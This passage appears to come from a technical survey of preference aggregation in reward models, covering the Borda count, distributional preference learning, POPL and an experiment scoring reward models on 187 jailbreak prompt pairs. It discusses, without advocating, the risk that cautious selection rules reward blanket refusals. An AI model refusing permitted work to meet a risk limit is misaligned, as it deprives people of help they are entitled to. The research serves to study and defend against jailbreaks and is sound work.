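The left side rises with r̂(y), so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models generalise from sparse data, so they only approximate the Borda rule.

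When judgements are noiseless and use a single criterion, the share of alternatives that a response beats is its percentile on that criterion. The Borda count therefore averages a response's percentiles across the hidden criteria, whereas average utility averages the values themselves. Multiplying every harmlessness value by five changes no percentile, so pooling avoids the scale problem of weighted sums. But pooling also ignores how bad the worst response is, because the lowest-ranked response gets the same percentile whether it is tactless or lethal.

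If every criterion favours one response over another, the pooled reward does too, a case that *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) works through. Pooling can therefore distort the ranking only where the criteria conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example, in which the columns show what each response is worth under three hidden contexts:

| Response | 60% of judgements | 30% | 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
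|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Response a has more than twice the average utility of response b, and 60% of judgements favour a over b. The reward model still ranks b first, because b is preferred to response c 90% of the time and a is preferred to c only 60% of the time.

This ranking depends on which responses the developer sampled. If c made up less than a quarter of the candidates, a would rank first. Response a would also rank first if the developer took a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take such votes, and that doing so replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The choice of how to sample responses and merge labels therefore affects the trade-off between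 objectives, although developers may regard it as a technical detail.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Under the Borda count, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6, although most people like blue best. The blue supporters could make blue win by pretending to prefer green to red, which would cut red's total to 4. This tactic needs at least three options, because with two the Borda count is a simple majority vote.

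Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. Conflicting objectives don't usually meet this condition, because they affect answers about explosives far more than answers about gardening.

No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average. Suppose response a is always worth 0 and b is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. If judgements are noiseless, they split evenly. They also split evenly if b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, even though b's average is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Noise would help here, because if labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model, about 61% would choose b in the first case and 39% in the second.

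*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a bound for noisy judgements of this kind. The best achievable average utility is at most

[(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))]²

times that of the Borda winner, where a larger k means that people choose more consistently. The bound is close to 1 when k is close to zero and about 6.4 when k is 5.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a distribution of scores across the hidden contexts. The QRM and URM reward models described earlier also output distributions, but they learn from ratings, while DPL needs only comparisons.

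The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. It predicts that a labeller will prefer a to b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to each observed choice.

The categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. The predicted probability that a is preferred to b is the chance that a random score from a's distribution exceeds one from b's, with ties counted as half. This version can represent two separate clusters of opinion, which a normal distribution can't.

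Only comparisons with several opponents can distinguish a small lead from a larger, noisier one. The win rate of a response with a wide spread hardly depends on its opponent. In the example above, a beats both b and c 60% of the time, even though b usually beats c. In practice, the network has to infer this pattern from similar responses.

In a test with artificial data, each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number, and the rest were equally likely to have a utility of twice their number or zero. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, which is about 0.89 for the option 0.79 and 0.50 for the option 0.9, even though 0.9 has the higher average utility. Distributional preference learning (DPL) correctly gave the options above 0.8 a large variance.

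To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = Var(μ)/(Var(μ) + average s²),

where the variance and the average are taken over responses. A value of 1 means that the text explains all the variation in reward, and lower values mean that hidden context explains more. They calculated it for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Training data | Mean and variance | Categorical |
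|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling lowered r² in both versions, so DPL detected the missing label without being given it. But a single r² is hard to interpret, since 0.53 is the value for pooled data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other. Part of the difference between versions may come from the categorical version's training loss, which slightly rewards spread-out distributions.

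Like QRM, DPL represents only aleatoric uncertainty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues make clear, so a narrow distribution doesn't mean that the model was trained on many similar answers.

A developer can use the distribution to choose the response whose low quantile is highest. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the 0.01 quantile is μ − 2.33s. Suppose response A is worth 2.0 to half the labellers and 0.6 to the other half, while B is worth 1.2 to everyone. A has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so its 0.01 quantile is −0.33, and the developer chooses B, whose quantile is 1.2. If DPL learned the two values exactly, A's quantile would be 0.6, its score on the worse objective. Choosing by a low quantile is therefore similar to judging each response by its worst objective, but the developer doesn't need to know what the objectives are.

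The quantile also determines how small a minority can block a response. A criterion behind 2% of the judgements could block one at the 0.01 quantile, but not at 0.1 if the distribution is accurate.

### The 2023 jailbreak experiment

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether DPL could help. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as reward models on the Anthropic data.

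In the original data, the prompt usually reveals the criterion, because most prompts in the harmlessness part are attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A random half of the data was therefore relabelled by GPT-3.5 using the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human labellers, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

They then collected 187 jailbreak prompts to which one model, ChatGPT or Claude, had responded safely and the other harmfully. The jailbreak rate is the share of these response pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with human labellers on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

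| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by mean | Pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by 0.01 quantile | Pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, by mean | Pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
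| Categorical DPL, by 0.01 quantile | Pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Switching from the mean to the low quantile cut the jailbreak rate by a third for mean-and-variance DPL and by more than half for categorical DPL. But with the mean, both had higher rates than the standard model, so it is fairer to compare their low-quantile results with the standard model's 25.1%, or 47 of the 187 pairs. Mean-and-variance DPL reduced this to 38 pairs, which is a difference of about one standard error and could easily be chance. Categorical DPL reduced it to 25, a difference of almost three standard errors if the two results were independent.

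These rates measure how the reward model ranks existing responses. Nobody trained a chatbot on these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a chatbot would give harmful answers. Training would also produce new responses, including some for which the learned distribution is wrong. Because each pair compares ChatGPT with Claude, differences in style may have affected the rankings.

The experiment also doesn't include a comparison with training separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combining them explicitly, the obvious alternative for a developer who has the labels. A limited search found no repeat of the experiment with a model newer than Llama 2.

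### Keeping a set of reward functions

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, POPL, that keeps a set of complete reward functions instead of a reward distribution for each response. POPL treats every comparison as a separate objective, which a reward function meets if it ranks the pair as the labeller did. No single function can satisfy contradictory comparisons, so POPL looks for a varied set of Pareto-optimal functions. Ideally, some fit the helpfulness judgements and others fit the harmlessness judgements.

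The search uses lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computing:

1. Start with a large group of random reward functions.
2. Put the comparisons in a random order.
3. Go through them one by one, keeping only the functions that rank the pair correctly. Skip any comparison that none of the remaining functions gets right.
4. When one function is left, or the comparisons run out, copy a surviving function into the next generation.
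5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the next generation is full, add random noise to its functions and start again from step 2.

Comparisons earlier in the order take priority, so different orders select reward functions that fit different criteria. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if judgements are noiseless, each hidden group's best policy is Pareto-optimal for the pooled comparisons. But a Pareto-optimal function may not match any real group, and with noisy labels it may be kept because it fits one mistaken judgement.

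Each function in the set scores every response, so POPL preserves information about how one group's rewards add up across responses, which DPL discards. Suppose a system acts twice, and each action is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other. If the same group benefits both times, the totals are 2 and 0, and if the groups take turns, both totals are 1. DPL gives the same distribution for each action in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this doesn't matter when a language model is trained on single responses, but it does in tasks with several steps.

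They repeated the jailbreak test using Siththaranjan and colleagues' Llama 2 reward model, changing only its last layer. They compared POPL with Bayesian reward extrapolation, which samples plausible reward functions on the assumption that a single Bradley-Terry reward explains all the judgements:

| Method | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reward extrapolation, mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
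| Bayesian reward extrapolation, 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL, mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

POPL's 15.0% and categorical DPL's 13.4% differ by only three pairs, too few to say which is better. The figures also reflect different levels of caution, since DPL's comes from the 0.01 quantile.

In the Bayesian model, the spread of reward estimates represents epistemic uncertainty about one shared reward. Choosing by a low percentile of those estimates hardly changed the jailbreak rate and reduced helpfulness accuracy to chance. Being pessimistic about limited data evidently didn't protect against a conflict between hidden objectives.

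### Treating disagreement as risk

The main objection to choosing by a low quantile is that it treats disagreement between people as if it were the developer's uncertainty. The developer may know the average reward precisely even though people disagree, and by certainty equivalence a risk-neutral developer should then ignore the spread. Penalising the spread favours answers that nobody dislikes much. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count already penalises polarising responses, which critics say favours bland ones, and a low quantile strengthens this effect. Refusals are a particular worry because, as *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) observes, a system can meet any limit on risk by refusing to answer anything.

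Much disagreement also has nothing to do with harm. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, where several people had judged each pair. In small hand-coded samples, different tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements. A penalty on spread would treat a thorough answer that some readers find too long the same way as one that some find dangerous.

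A low quantile doesn't automatically favour refusals. Suppose a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1.5 for harmlessness. Its worst score is 0, compared with 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the rule ranks the refusal last and the guarded answer first. The rule works this way only if the pooled data include enough helpfulness judgements that mark down needless refusals. The helpfulness test in the jailbreak experiment probably didn't check this, because most of its pairs probably compare two attempts to help.

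*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that caution needn't make answers worse. Its method samples several responses and calculates each one's entropic effective reward across raters. The most successful version then picks the least controversial of the responses nearly tied for the highest value. The paper tests it with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot prompts, human raters who had no part in the selection gave its choices an average of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for the responses with the highest average score. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the averages were 8.34 and 7.62.

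The cautious rule probably raised the average by correcting for estimation error. If the averages were exact, no rule could beat choosing the response with the highest one. But with the same number of raters, a controversial response has a less certain average, which makes it more prone to the winner's curse. The improvement therefore doesn't show that disagreement itself deserves a penalty.

Zou and colleagues distinguish a penalty for estimation error, which should shrink as ratings accumulate, from a penalty for risk, which should not. DPL's low quantile is a penalty for risk, so it needs a justification other than estimation error, such as a wish to protect whichever group or objective fares worst. In the college admissions example, that could mean including the Pell Grants, because leaving them out is very bad for poorer students. But DPL would have to learn how strongly those students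 feel, which comparisons may not reveal.

When several human ratings aren't available, Zou and colleagues estimate disagreement from the standard deviation of a reward model's scores across reworded versions of a response. This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement. Of the 100 prompts with the highest estimates, 64 were also among the 100 that people disagreed about most. They recommend the estimate for screening prompts, not for measuring how much people disagree.

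Screening may also be the safer use of DPL. Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage developers to read the responses with the widest distributions and work out what the labellers disagreed about. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, about a fifth of the disagreements involved a prompt with more than one valid interpretation. In those cases, the system could ask the user which one they meant.
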